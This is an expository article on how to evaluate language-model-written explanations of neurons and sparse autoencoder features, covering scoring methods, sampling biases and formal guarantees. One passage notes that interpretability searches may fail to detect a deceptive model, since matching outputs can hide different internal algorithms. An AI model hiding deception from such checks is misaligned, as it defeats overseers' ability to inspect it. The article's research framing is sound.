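# Evaluating interpretability methods empirically when no theoretical guarantee is available

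## How language models are used as explainers, and why no proof covers them

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, converts text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers and ends with a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its designers choose the training procedure but not what the intermediate numbers come to represent. Researchers used to work this out by hand, one part of the network at a time. Modern models have far too many parts for that, so since 2023 researchers have increasingly used other language models to read the evidence and write explanations in ordinary English.

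A language model's explanation can be fluent but wrong. No theorem guarantees that it is true, so people who propose a method for generating such explanations have to justify the method and each of its design choices with experiments.

The *target model* is the model being explained. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the target model computes at one layer and one position in the text. For example, when the smallest GPT-2 model processes "the river bank", each layer computes 768 numbers for the word "bank". The *explainer* is the language model that writes the explanation, and the *scorer* is the language model or procedure that grades it.

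### Three things to explain

Most work explains a *unit*, meaning any part of the target model that receives its own explanation. A single neuron is the simplest case, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to split the activation into cleaner parts. An SAE turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$ and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

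$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training balances accurate reconstruction against the number of non-zero entries in $f$, and typically fewer than 1% of the entries are non-zero for any one input. Each entry is a unit called a *feature*, and an SAE usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 of them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. One feature is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and a reader would label it mathematics. Another is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", and a reader would label it typos.

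Explaining a *single activation* is a different problem, because the explanation must say what the target model's internal state contains at one word of one text, whatever its parts do elsewhere. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes how researchers train language models to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers they already know from the source text. A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, trains a model that describes the activation together with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description. The descriptions are readable and informative, but they also contain verifiably false claims about the text the target model was processing, and the rate of these claims does not fall with training.

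The third object is the target model's *answer*. A user asks why the model gave it, and a language model writes out reasons. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) call this local explanation, as opposed to global explanation of the model as a whole. They put hallucinated explanations, which are incorrect or baseless, first among the new problems that language models bring to interpretability.

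Plausibility and faithfulness are often confused, and the difference between them is clearest in explanations of a model's answers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the explanation given to the judge cites earlier convictions when the model relied on the defendant's postcode. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the judge is worse off than with no explanation. A separate text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible explanations, with no guarantee that they are faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists faithfulness as an open validation problem because nobody can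 observe the model's decision process directly, researchers use different stand-in tests with different assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

### One unit through the pipeline

The usual procedure for explaining units comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023), in which GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly.

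In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version for SAE features. They ran the target model over 10 million tokens of web text, in chunks of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active. For one feature, the passages included "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". An explainer received passages like these, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and wrote a description: prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return, reversal or shift. A scorer then received the description and a new set of passages, without the activations, and predicted which ones activate the feature. It accepted "We needed to go back to" and rejected a passage about a baritone. The *explanation score* measures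 how well the scorer sorts the passages.

Writing explanations this way costs about $200 per million features, which explains much of its appeal. But the explanations can't be checked against an independent record of what each feature does, because none exists. Language models both write and grade the explanations, which Kim and colleagues call a self-referential loop.

Every step can also be done in different ways. The pipeline in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) follows the same outline but differs in nearly every setting.

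| Choice | Paulo and colleagues | *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 million tokens of web text | About 500,000 tokens of articles for explaining, another 500,000 for testing |
| Passages for the explainer | 40 active passages of 32 tokens | Up to 10 of the most active, plus 5 from each quarter of the range of activation strength |
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 70b Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each in turn |
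| Scorer | Llama 70b, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 for comparison | Whichever of the two models did not write the description |
| Passages for the scorer | 100 active, spread over all strengths, and 100 inactive | Up to 50 active, 50 random inactive, and up to 50 inactive ones on which a similar feature is active |

Researchers also have to choose the prompt. In the 2023 study, two team members ran many experiments just to settle the prompts and scoring parameters. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for this kind of work, offers 15 ways of obtaining units, 3 ways of interpreting them and 7 metrics.

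These settings change the explanations. When Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer only the most strongly activating passages, it wrote concise, specific descriptions that failed on weaker activations. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths made some descriptions too broad to be informative. Neither option is correct in general, and without a theorem to justify choosing one, researchers have to justify their choice with measurements.

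### Reliability and validity

The measurement itself can be unreliable or invalid. It is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same score, and *valid* if the score measures what its users say it measures. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested reliability alone. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, and compared the effect of all this with the effect of switching to a different SAE design. The pipeline choices together moved scores more than the SAE design did, for all four kinds of score and both target models. In one case (a score based on predicting activations token by token, with the small model Pythia-160M as target) the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and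 the SAE design for less than 7%. Average scores looked steady throughout. But for three of the four kinds of score, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would produce, or less. Anyone who picks out a feature for its high score is therefore relying partly on luck.

Repeating an evaluation would not fix a validity problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines a widely used format in which each activating passage is a 17-token window centered on the feature's peak, so the peak is always the ninth token. A scorer can learn this kind of regularity and ignore the explanation. A small scorer trained without explanations reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them, so most of the latter score is not evidence about the explanations.

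### What a guarantee would have to state

A proof would remove the need for some of this testing, and it is worth being exact about what it would have to contain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) supplies a convenient form. (The title refers to a brain-scan study in which standard statistics found "emotional" activity in a dead fish.) One first fixes a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the target model, and a measure $D$ of how far an explanation's answer lies from the true one. The error of an explanation $e$ is then its average miss:

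$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\,D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer that } e \text{ implies})\,\big]$$

A guarantee is a bound on this error, or on a worst-case version of it, that holds under named assumptions.

Guarantees like this exist for other kinds of explanation. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) deals with provably sufficient explanations, where the explanation is a subset of the input features (here "feature" means a part of the input, such as one column of a table). The guarantee is that if those features keep their values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the others take. This setting has everything a guarantee needs, which is a finite class of subsets, a yes-or-no definition of error, and a bound of zero. But according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), finding the smallest such subset for a standard neural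 network can take a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of input features, and each check is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites work that extends guarantees to large foundation models and to chain-of-thought explanations. Two recent results apply to settings closer to the explanation of units.

### A bound for neurons and a fixed list of concepts

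Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider methods that label a neuron by choosing a concept from a list $C$. They treat the neuron as a function $f$ from inputs to numbers, and a concept such as "cat" as a function $c$ that gives the probability that the concept is present in an input. The method computes the similarity between $f$ and every concept in $C$ on a sample of $n$ inputs, then picks the concept with the highest similarity, $\hat{c}$. A concept can score highest on this sample by chance.

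The theorem limits the luck. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured similarity of every concept in the list lies within $r$ of its true value over the whole distribution, and so the winner is at most $2r$ worse than the best concept available. If similarity means plain accuracy (how often the neuron and the concept agree), then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,198 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, $r$ is about 0.023, so the chosen label falls short of the best one by at most 0.046. Lengthening the list to 20,000 words raises that limit only to 0.052. For AUROC, which measures how well the neuron's activation separates images with the concept from images without it, the bound is much looser when concepts are rare. If each concept appears in one image in a thousand, the same 10,000 images give an $r$ of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which guarantees nothing.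 Reducing $r$ to 0.05 would take over two million images.

The theorem assumes a finite list of concepts and images drawn independently from one distribution. For a second result, on stability, Yan and colleagues resample the images 100 times, rerun the labelling each time, and collect the most frequent labels until they cover 95 of the 100 runs. They then bound the probability that this set contains the right concept. This bound requires two more assumptions, that the right concept is on the list and that its similarity to the neuron exceeds every other concept's by a fixed margin. It adds up probabilities as if the runs were independent, although all the resamples come from one dataset. The framework allows for text models and SAE features, but the experiments use only vision models.

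### A bound on the stand-in network

The result in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies to language models and concerns a different step in the explanation. Strictly, a statement that an SAE feature is active is a statement about the SAE. Ladner and Althoff call SAEs and related networks interpretable replacement networks because analysts read them in place of the target model. (The main related network is the transcoder, which imitates one of the target model's sublayers instead of reconstructing an activation.) If the replacement stops matching the target model, its features no longer describe that model.

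Ladner and Althoff define the gap as the largest difference, in any single coordinate, between what the target model and the replacement compute at a layer, over a region of activations. The region represents a sentence and its rewordings by synonyms. Verification software certifies an upper bound that holds for every point in the region, including untested ones, and a search for bad cases supplies a lower bound. On GPT-2 the gap was substantial at every layer and grew in the later ones. The lower bound grew too, so the growth is not just the result of a loose upper bound. Retraining one SAE with the certified bound as part of its objective cut the bound by about 90%. Even so, of the 20 most active features for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 under rewording.

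The assumptions are fairly strong, and the certificates cover one layer at a time. The software cannot yet follow a set of sentences through the entire model, so Ladner and Althoff build the region at each layer from sampled activations. A small gap also does not show that the replacement works in the same way as the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, so if a search of the replacement finds no signs of deception, the only conclusion it supports is "we did not find it here".

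The certificate covers only the numbers, not the feature labels. In the paper's leading example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features about pathogens, but swapping in a synonym activates features about workplace culture instead. Both readings depend on the labels, which a language model wrote by summarising some activating text. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) likewise studies its subject through compact formal proofs but relies on a language model to check its feature explanations. A GPT-4o judge receives 10 strongly activating tokens and 15 random ones and has to pick those that match the explanation.

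### Why free prose stays outside

One obstacle is that the set of possible sentences is open, while the bound for neurons needs a finite list. Limiting sentence length would supply one. Thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 make $10^{150}$ sequences, and because the formula uses only the logarithm of the list's size, 10,000 texts would still give an accuracy bound of $2r \approx 0.26$. That bound is useless for an SAE feature. Paulo and colleagues report that a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so the explanation "never active" is already right more than 99.99% of the time. The margin assumption also fails, since "verbs of returning" and "words for going back" would tie. An explainer also writes a sentence without searching the whole set for the best one.

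Testing only the sentence the explainer wrote, on fresh texts, avoids the problem of the open set because the list then has a single member. With 100 independent texts, the measured accuracy is within 0.14 of the true accuracy at 95% confidence. This guarantee covers only how often the unit agrees with the scorer's reading of the sentence. The main difficulty is that a sentence, unlike a concept on a list, does not come with a function that determines whether it applies to each input, so a person or model has to interpret it.

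The guarantee would therefore have to cover the language models that write and check the explanations. It could leave out the explainer if the checker were sound, just as mathematicians need not trust a proof's author if they can check the proof reliably. But the checker here is another large network whose workings nobody has explained, and its errors may resemble the explainer's. Kim and colleagues note that different explainers often write contradictory explanations of the same feature, and that different metrics can disagree about the same explanation. They recommend comparing several explainers and metrics and bringing a human back to inspect the disagreements. This is sensible, though they concede that explainers may agree because they share biases.

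The deepest problem is that an explanation often can't be judged true or false until someone chooses a test. In an example OpenAI gave in 2023, a neuron that activates on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. "Active on full stops" is correct in either case but omits the neuron's function. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite case, a feature that makes the target model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. *ADAG* (2026) therefore uses one prompt to describe what activates a neuron and another to describe what the neuron contributes to, so a single neuron can have two different and equally valid descriptions.

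Sentences about a single activation are even less precise. "The model is planning a rhyme here" could mean that a reader of the activation can recover the rhyme word from it, that later layers use that information, or that editing the activation would change the rhyme. One of these claims can be true while another is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats substituting one for another as a failure in its own right, for instance when researchers show that a concept is recoverable from an activation and report that the network computes it. Even after researchers choose a test, several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. Barez and colleagues attribute part of this to human choices about the level of description and ask whether one should expect a unique correct explanation at all. Even if the network runs a definite algorithm and the right explanation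 is the one that matches it, as a realist would argue, researchers still need evidence that singles out that explanation, and they lack it for most questions now in use.

### Questions left to experiment

Without a proof, an author can still ask questions that have measurable answers:

- On texts that the explainer never received, does the explanation help to predict where the unit is active, and does it do better than a rule that ignores the explanation?
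- If someone edits the input, or the unit itself, does the target model's behaviour change in the way the explanation implies?
- How high a score does a shuffled explanation get, or an explanation of a network with random weights?
- Which of the method's design choices produce its results, and do the results survive another draw of passages?
- In cases where researchers know the answer independently, do the true explanations get the high scores?
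- Can a second model rebuild an activation from its description, and is the description then true?
- When a model names a reason for its answer, does taking that reason away change the answer?
- Do people or other models predict the target model's behaviour, or find its hidden faults, better with the explanation than without it?

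## Scoring an explanation by predicting activations

If an explanation correctly describes when a unit is active, someone who has read only the explanation should be able to predict the unit's activations on new text. Most explanation scores use this idea. They differ in what the scorer must predict and which texts it is given.

### Simulation

OpenAI scored its 2023 explanations by a procedure called simulation. The scorer reads the explanation and a new passage and predicts a number for every token, and the target model supplies the true numbers. The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

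$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the scorer's prediction, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the predictions and activations have a perfect positive linear relation, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation.

Suppose a six-token passage has true activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 0, and the explanation leads the scorer to predict 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0. The averages are 1.67 and 1, the numerator is 38 and the denominator is about 39.2, so the correlation is about 0.97, even though the explanation missed one of the two tokens that activate the unit. If it had caught the weaker token and missed the stronger one (predictions 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0), the correlation would have been 0.05. Large activations dominate the sums, so the score depends mainly on whether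 the explanation gets the peaks right. The score also ignores scale. Predicting 3 instead of 6 on the third token gives the same 0.97, which is reasonable, since a sentence in English can hardly convey a unit's numerical range.

Scores on real units are usually much lower. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists the first five features of one SAE with their GPT-4 descriptions. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. All three descriptions sound sensible, so a reader couldn't guess the scores from the wording.

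A low score is hard to interpret because the explanation may be wrong, the unit may have no short description, or the scorer may be bad at the task. The choice of scorer can affect the score. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced higher simulation scores on average than Llama 70b. High scores also need care. OpenAI's threshold of 0.8 meant that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, but a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained even after the best possible rescaling of the predictions.

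The research group EleutherAI raised a different complaint in July 2024, that simulation scores overly broad explanations too leniently. Its example is a feature active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, with perfect *recall* (it finds every token that activates the feature) but low *precision* (many of the tokens it picks out do not activate the feature). "'Stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with perfect precision but low recall. According to EleutherAI, a scorer could mark every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation.

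The formula itself is not to blame for this. For a unit that is simply on or off, and rarely on, the correlation is approximately

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

which penalises both faults equally. Suppose that only a quarter of the occurrences of "stop" in the scored text follow "don't" or "won't". The broad explanation then has a precision of 0.25 and scores about 0.5. But if every passage comes from the places where the feature is active, nearly every "stop" in them is of the right kind, and the same explanation scores close to 1. The leniency comes from the choice of passages.

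### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the scorer must process every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this effort is unnecessary for SAE features. A feature is zero almost everywhere, so a predictor that only classifies it as "on" or "off", and uses its average strength for "on", would already capture most of the variance. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating text.

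In *detection*, the scorer decides whether a whole passage activates the unit, as it did for the feature about returning and reversal. EleutherAI originally used 50 activating passages for each feature, five from each tenth of the range of activation strength, and 20 random passages that did not activate it. Because the two groups differ in size, it reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups. The scorer does not have to find the token that activates the unit, so an explanation can do well by identifying the right kind of context even if it is wrong about the word.

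Detection is now a routine measure. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses it to support the claim that a language model built to keep few neurons active is easier to interpret. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron (10 did and 10 did not). Accuracy averaged 0.866, a 43% relative improvement over an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies that the ordinary model scored about 0.61. The difference is larger relative to chance. Guessing would give 0.5, and the sparse model exceeds that by more than three times as much as the ordinary model does.

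*Fuzzing* tests whether an explanation identifies the tokens that activate a unit. The scorer is given passages that all activate the unit, with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marks are on the activating tokens or on others chosen at random. This is close to simulation, and in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing was the score that correlated best with it. However, fuzzing can miss errors about context. For example, a feature might be active on "the" only in legal documents but be explained as "the definite article". The explanation passes fuzzing because the correctly marked tokens are all "the", but it fails detection because almost every passage contains "the". For this reason, Paulo and colleagues recommend running both.

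When EleutherAI inspected individual features by hand, the scorer mostly recognised correct marks but did badly at rejecting incorrect ones. In its set of 70 passages, 50 had correct marks, so a scorer that always answered "correct" would reach 71% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, so it helps to know which of the two a paper reports.

### Surprisal and purity

*Surprisal* scoring does not ask the scorer for a judgement. A language model $\mathcal{M}$ reads a passage $x$ twice, once after the explanation $z$ and once after a fixed dummy explanation $\tilde z$, and the researcher records how much more probable the real explanation makes the passage:

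$$V(x) = \log p_{\mathcal{M}}(x \mid z) - \log p_{\mathcal{M}}(x \mid \tilde z)$$

An explanation such as "legal terms" should make a court report less surprising to the model but leave a recipe about as surprising as before. The score is the AUROC of $V$ for distinguishing activating passages from non-activating ones. In principle it rewards explanations that identify both the right context and the right words, but it depends on how well the model's predictions adjust to a one-sentence explanation. Paulo and colleagues found that surprisal correlated least with their other scores. They also tried an *embedding* score, which uses a small model to turn the explanation and the passages into vectors and measures whether activating passages lie closer to the explanation than non-activating ones do.

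Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well explanations fitted particular passages, using 81 explanations and 700 passages. The table compares each score with those ratings and gives its cost with Llama 70b as the scorer, except in the last row, where the cost is for a commercial embedding model.

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
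| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one pass | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | not estimated |
| Embedding | 0.32 | $50 |

Raters gave the top mark to an explanation that "describes the activation of the tokens", which is close to what fuzzing measures. This gave fuzzing an advantage, so the ranking does not establish which score is best.

*Purity* concerns the unit as much as the sentence. It is the share of the unit's activity that falls under one description:

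$$\text{purity} = \frac{\text{activating passages that fit the description}}{\text{all activating passages}}$$

Purity is another name for the explanation's recall, and it has the same weakness, since a description as broad as "English text" gives nearly every unit a purity of 1 on an English corpus. Purity also depends on the threshold above which an activation counts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) describes a neuron that activates strongly on the Titanic and weakly on voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. This neuron is pure if the threshold is high, but at a low threshold it is impure unless the description is broadened.

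A high score on another test also doesn't imply that a neuron responds to only one kind of text. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, examines three neurons in a Gemma model that each respond to several kinds. One responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its explanation scored 0.93. The explanations for the other two scored 0.79 and 0.64. Filtering for scores above 0.9 would have kept the first neuron as well understood.

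### Which texts the scorer sees

Each of these scores is an average over passages, so what it measures depends on how the passages are chosen. If they all come from the unit's strongest activations, the score measures how well the explanation describes what drives the unit to its peaks. If they are a random sample of everything that activates the unit, the score measures how well the explanation describes what the unit usually responds to, and weak activations weigh heavily because they tend to be common. Adding passages that don't activate the unit also tests whether the explanation can be used to predict when the unit will be inactive.

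Early work on SAEs scored explanations on a mix of top-activating and random passages, largely to save money. Including top passages reduces the noise in a small sample but introduces bias. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from top passages were better than others at rejecting text that doesn't activate the feature, but worse on weaker activations. A test confined to top passages would have missed this weakness, and they criticise the common practice of both writing and scoring explanations from top activations. Human evaluation has the same problem. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, reports that existing crowdsourced evaluations typically show people only the highest-activating inputs, and that the results are unreliable.

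Silent passages are much more common in real text than in the test, so a scorer that does well on the test can still raise many false alarms in practice. If a scorer accepts 95% of the activating passages and wrongly accepts 5% of the silent ones, its accuracy on a balanced test is 95%. In ordinary text, where a feature might be active in one passage out of 10,000, the same scorer will raise more than 500 false alarms for every correct hit. Testing on 100 silent passages doesn't help much, because a scorer that correctly rejects all 100 could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, or 300 false alarms per hit.

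Random silent passages are also too easy. Few of them contain the word "stop" at all, so they can't expose the explanation that forgot about "don't". EleutherAI proposed drawing silent passages from features whose directions in activation space lie close to the one under test. These are near misses, and an explanation has to be precise to exclude them. (Regularities in how researchers build the test items can inflate scores too, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found.)

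The choice of corpus and chunk length determines whether thousands of features activate at all, and so whether they can be explained. On the 256-token chunks of web text that Paulo and colleagues used, 15% of the features in an average layer of one SAE (131,000 features) never activated. That fell to 5% with chunks of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and to 1% with a corpus closer to the training data, even with short chunks.

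One response is to write activating text instead of searching for it. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a language model to write passages whose activations point as closely as possible in a given direction. The passages activated 89% of SAE features that the model had not trained on, and they beat a search through 10 million tokens in most of the languages and subject areas held out from training. Running the target model on a passage shows whether it activates the unit, but a reader still has to work out what the passages have in common.

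### Goodfire's neuron study

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that researchers can interpret neurons directly, without an SAE. This is the largest recent claim to rest on prediction tests. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks ("experts").

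They first tested which activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on every pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. For the remaining strong activations, they traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into *modes*, one for each job the neuron does. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far larger effects than the rest. As a baseline they used random directions in activation space. Because a random direction blends many neurons, it tests whether the same analysis would find just a few modes in anything. Cunningham and colleagues had also used random directions as a baseline for simulation scores. SAE features in a small model scored far better than the alternatives in early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer.

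Research agents, language models that can run experiments on a neuron, then wrote the descriptions. This is a considerable change from 2023, when GPT-4 wrote an explanation from a list of passages, although OpenAI had already found that scores improved when GPT-4 thought up counterexamples and revised its explanation in light of the results. Tigges and colleagues evaluated the descriptions in four ways:

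- *Detection*: a judge model that had read the description predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- *Mode classification*: this test concerns the neuron's separate jobs, which a plain yes or no about activity can't distinguish.
- *Simulation*: the judge predicted the activation token by token, and the predictions recovered 73% of the damage done by knocking the neuron out.
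- *Input synthesis*: from the description, the judge wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test uses a different yardstick from OpenAI's. In place of a correlation, it measures

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{damage that the predicted activations undo}}{\text{most damage that could be undone}}$$

This improves on the correlation in one respect, because an error on a token where the neuron makes no difference to the model does not lower the score. But it is still a prediction test. If the predicted activations are close to the true ones, the model will recover whether or not the description indicates what the neuron's output is for.

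The 73% also applies only where activations are strong. Tigges and colleagues defend this restriction by citing their finding that weak activations hardly matter, which may not hold for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. To stay within it, the largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons for each token, and the smallest 37.9%. Even in Goodfire's own model, the share kept rises from 7.8% to about 18% if we count an expert that is always switched on, which the original test left alone.

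The detection figure may be inflated by easy silent passages, since random text is rarely about any particular neuron's subject and a description that names only the general topic could score well. Input synthesis is more impressive because the neurons responded to text generated from the descriptions, outside the corpus. But it compares only peak activations, and a neuron that responds to several kinds of input can reach a record activation on one of them even if the description is wrong about the others. EleutherAI noted this problem in its own version of the test, where a model asked for examples of "stop" might write only sentences with "don't" and never try "won't".

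### Does the dataset decide how interpretable a unit looks?

Four days after Goodfire's paper appeared, testingthewaters (2026) objected in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the paper's conclusions depend on the prompts and documents it used. People want interpretability largely to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which are rare in ordinary text. The post proposes tests on patterns that the model must learn within the prompt, gibberish, strings known to provoke strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to break the model's safeguards. It also suggests, as a minimum standard, that an explanation should be more informative about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt.

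The post contains no measurements, so it does not show that Goodfire's descriptions would fail on such texts, but other evidence makes the worry reasonable. Changing the corpus reduced the share of silent SAE features from 15% to 1%. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. If a router sends mostly numbers to one expert, every neuron there will look like a number neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the grouping. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

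Goodfire's input synthesis result also shows that even a very large corpus can leave out a neuron's strongest inputs. In some cases, a judge used the neuron's description to write text that activated it more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens. Someone with only the corpus would not have known these inputs were missing.

For the same reason, comparisons across years need caution. OpenAI's 2023 project found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project and is now at Goodfire, contrasts this with an estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. The two figures come from different models and methods, and they define "interpretable" differently. Cammarata acknowledges that the newer number depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts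 as one thing. Some of the increase is probably real, given the results on detection and simulation, but the two percentages are not enough to determine how much.

### When a unit is active and what it does

A high prediction score is good evidence that the explanation summarises when the unit is active on text like that used in the test. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its explanations describe correlations, so even a high-scoring one could do very poorly on a different kind of text.

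Scores based on predicting activations also leave out what the unit contributes to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a clear example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron adds the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

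A low score can be just as misleading when a feature, like the one for reputation words, is easier to describe by its effect than by what activates it. EleutherAI found one in the small model Pythia that promotes "her", "she", "herself" and "hers" but is active on function words and punctuation. The explanation "promotes gendered pronouns" is short and true, but it barely helps a scorer predict which commas activate the feature.

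An explanation can therefore predict when a neuron activates without predicting the neuron's effect, or the reverse, and choosing different passages won't fix that. Paulo and colleagues cite a re-test of neuron explanations in which activation-prediction scores did not reflect how well an explanation predicted the effect of intervening on the neuron.

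## Testing cause by changing the input or the model's internals

An explanation can predict a unit's activations perfectly even if the unit has no influence on the target model's answer. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses. Correlation with activations is evidence that the model encodes the information, but to find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

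*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had them search 131,072 SAE features in a Gemma model for the best match. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 on how well its features separated texts expressing the concept from similar texts without it, and features chosen by experts scored 98.92. Tan and colleagues then added each feature's direction to the model's activations to see whether the replies moved towards the concept. On this test, the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts 57.75. The experts had an advantage because some of their features came from public collections of features already used for steering. Even so, their 26-point lead on the second test could not have been predicted from their 6-point lead on the first.

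Researchers can intervene on the text that goes into the target model or on the activations inside it.

### Deleting the cited words

Many explanations of an answer name the words that it depended on. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of this kind, defined two tests that are still standard. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the target model gives to its original answer on input $x$, and let $r$ be the cited words:

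$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone})$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the words that matter should make the model less confident in its answer. It should also have low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should barely reduce that confidence.

Suppose a model calls a review positive with probability 0.90. The probability falls to 0.35 without the words an explanation cites, and to 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, which both look good. But if deleting the same number of random words lowers the probability to 0.50, a drop of 0.40, then only 0.15 of the 0.55 comes from the choice of words.

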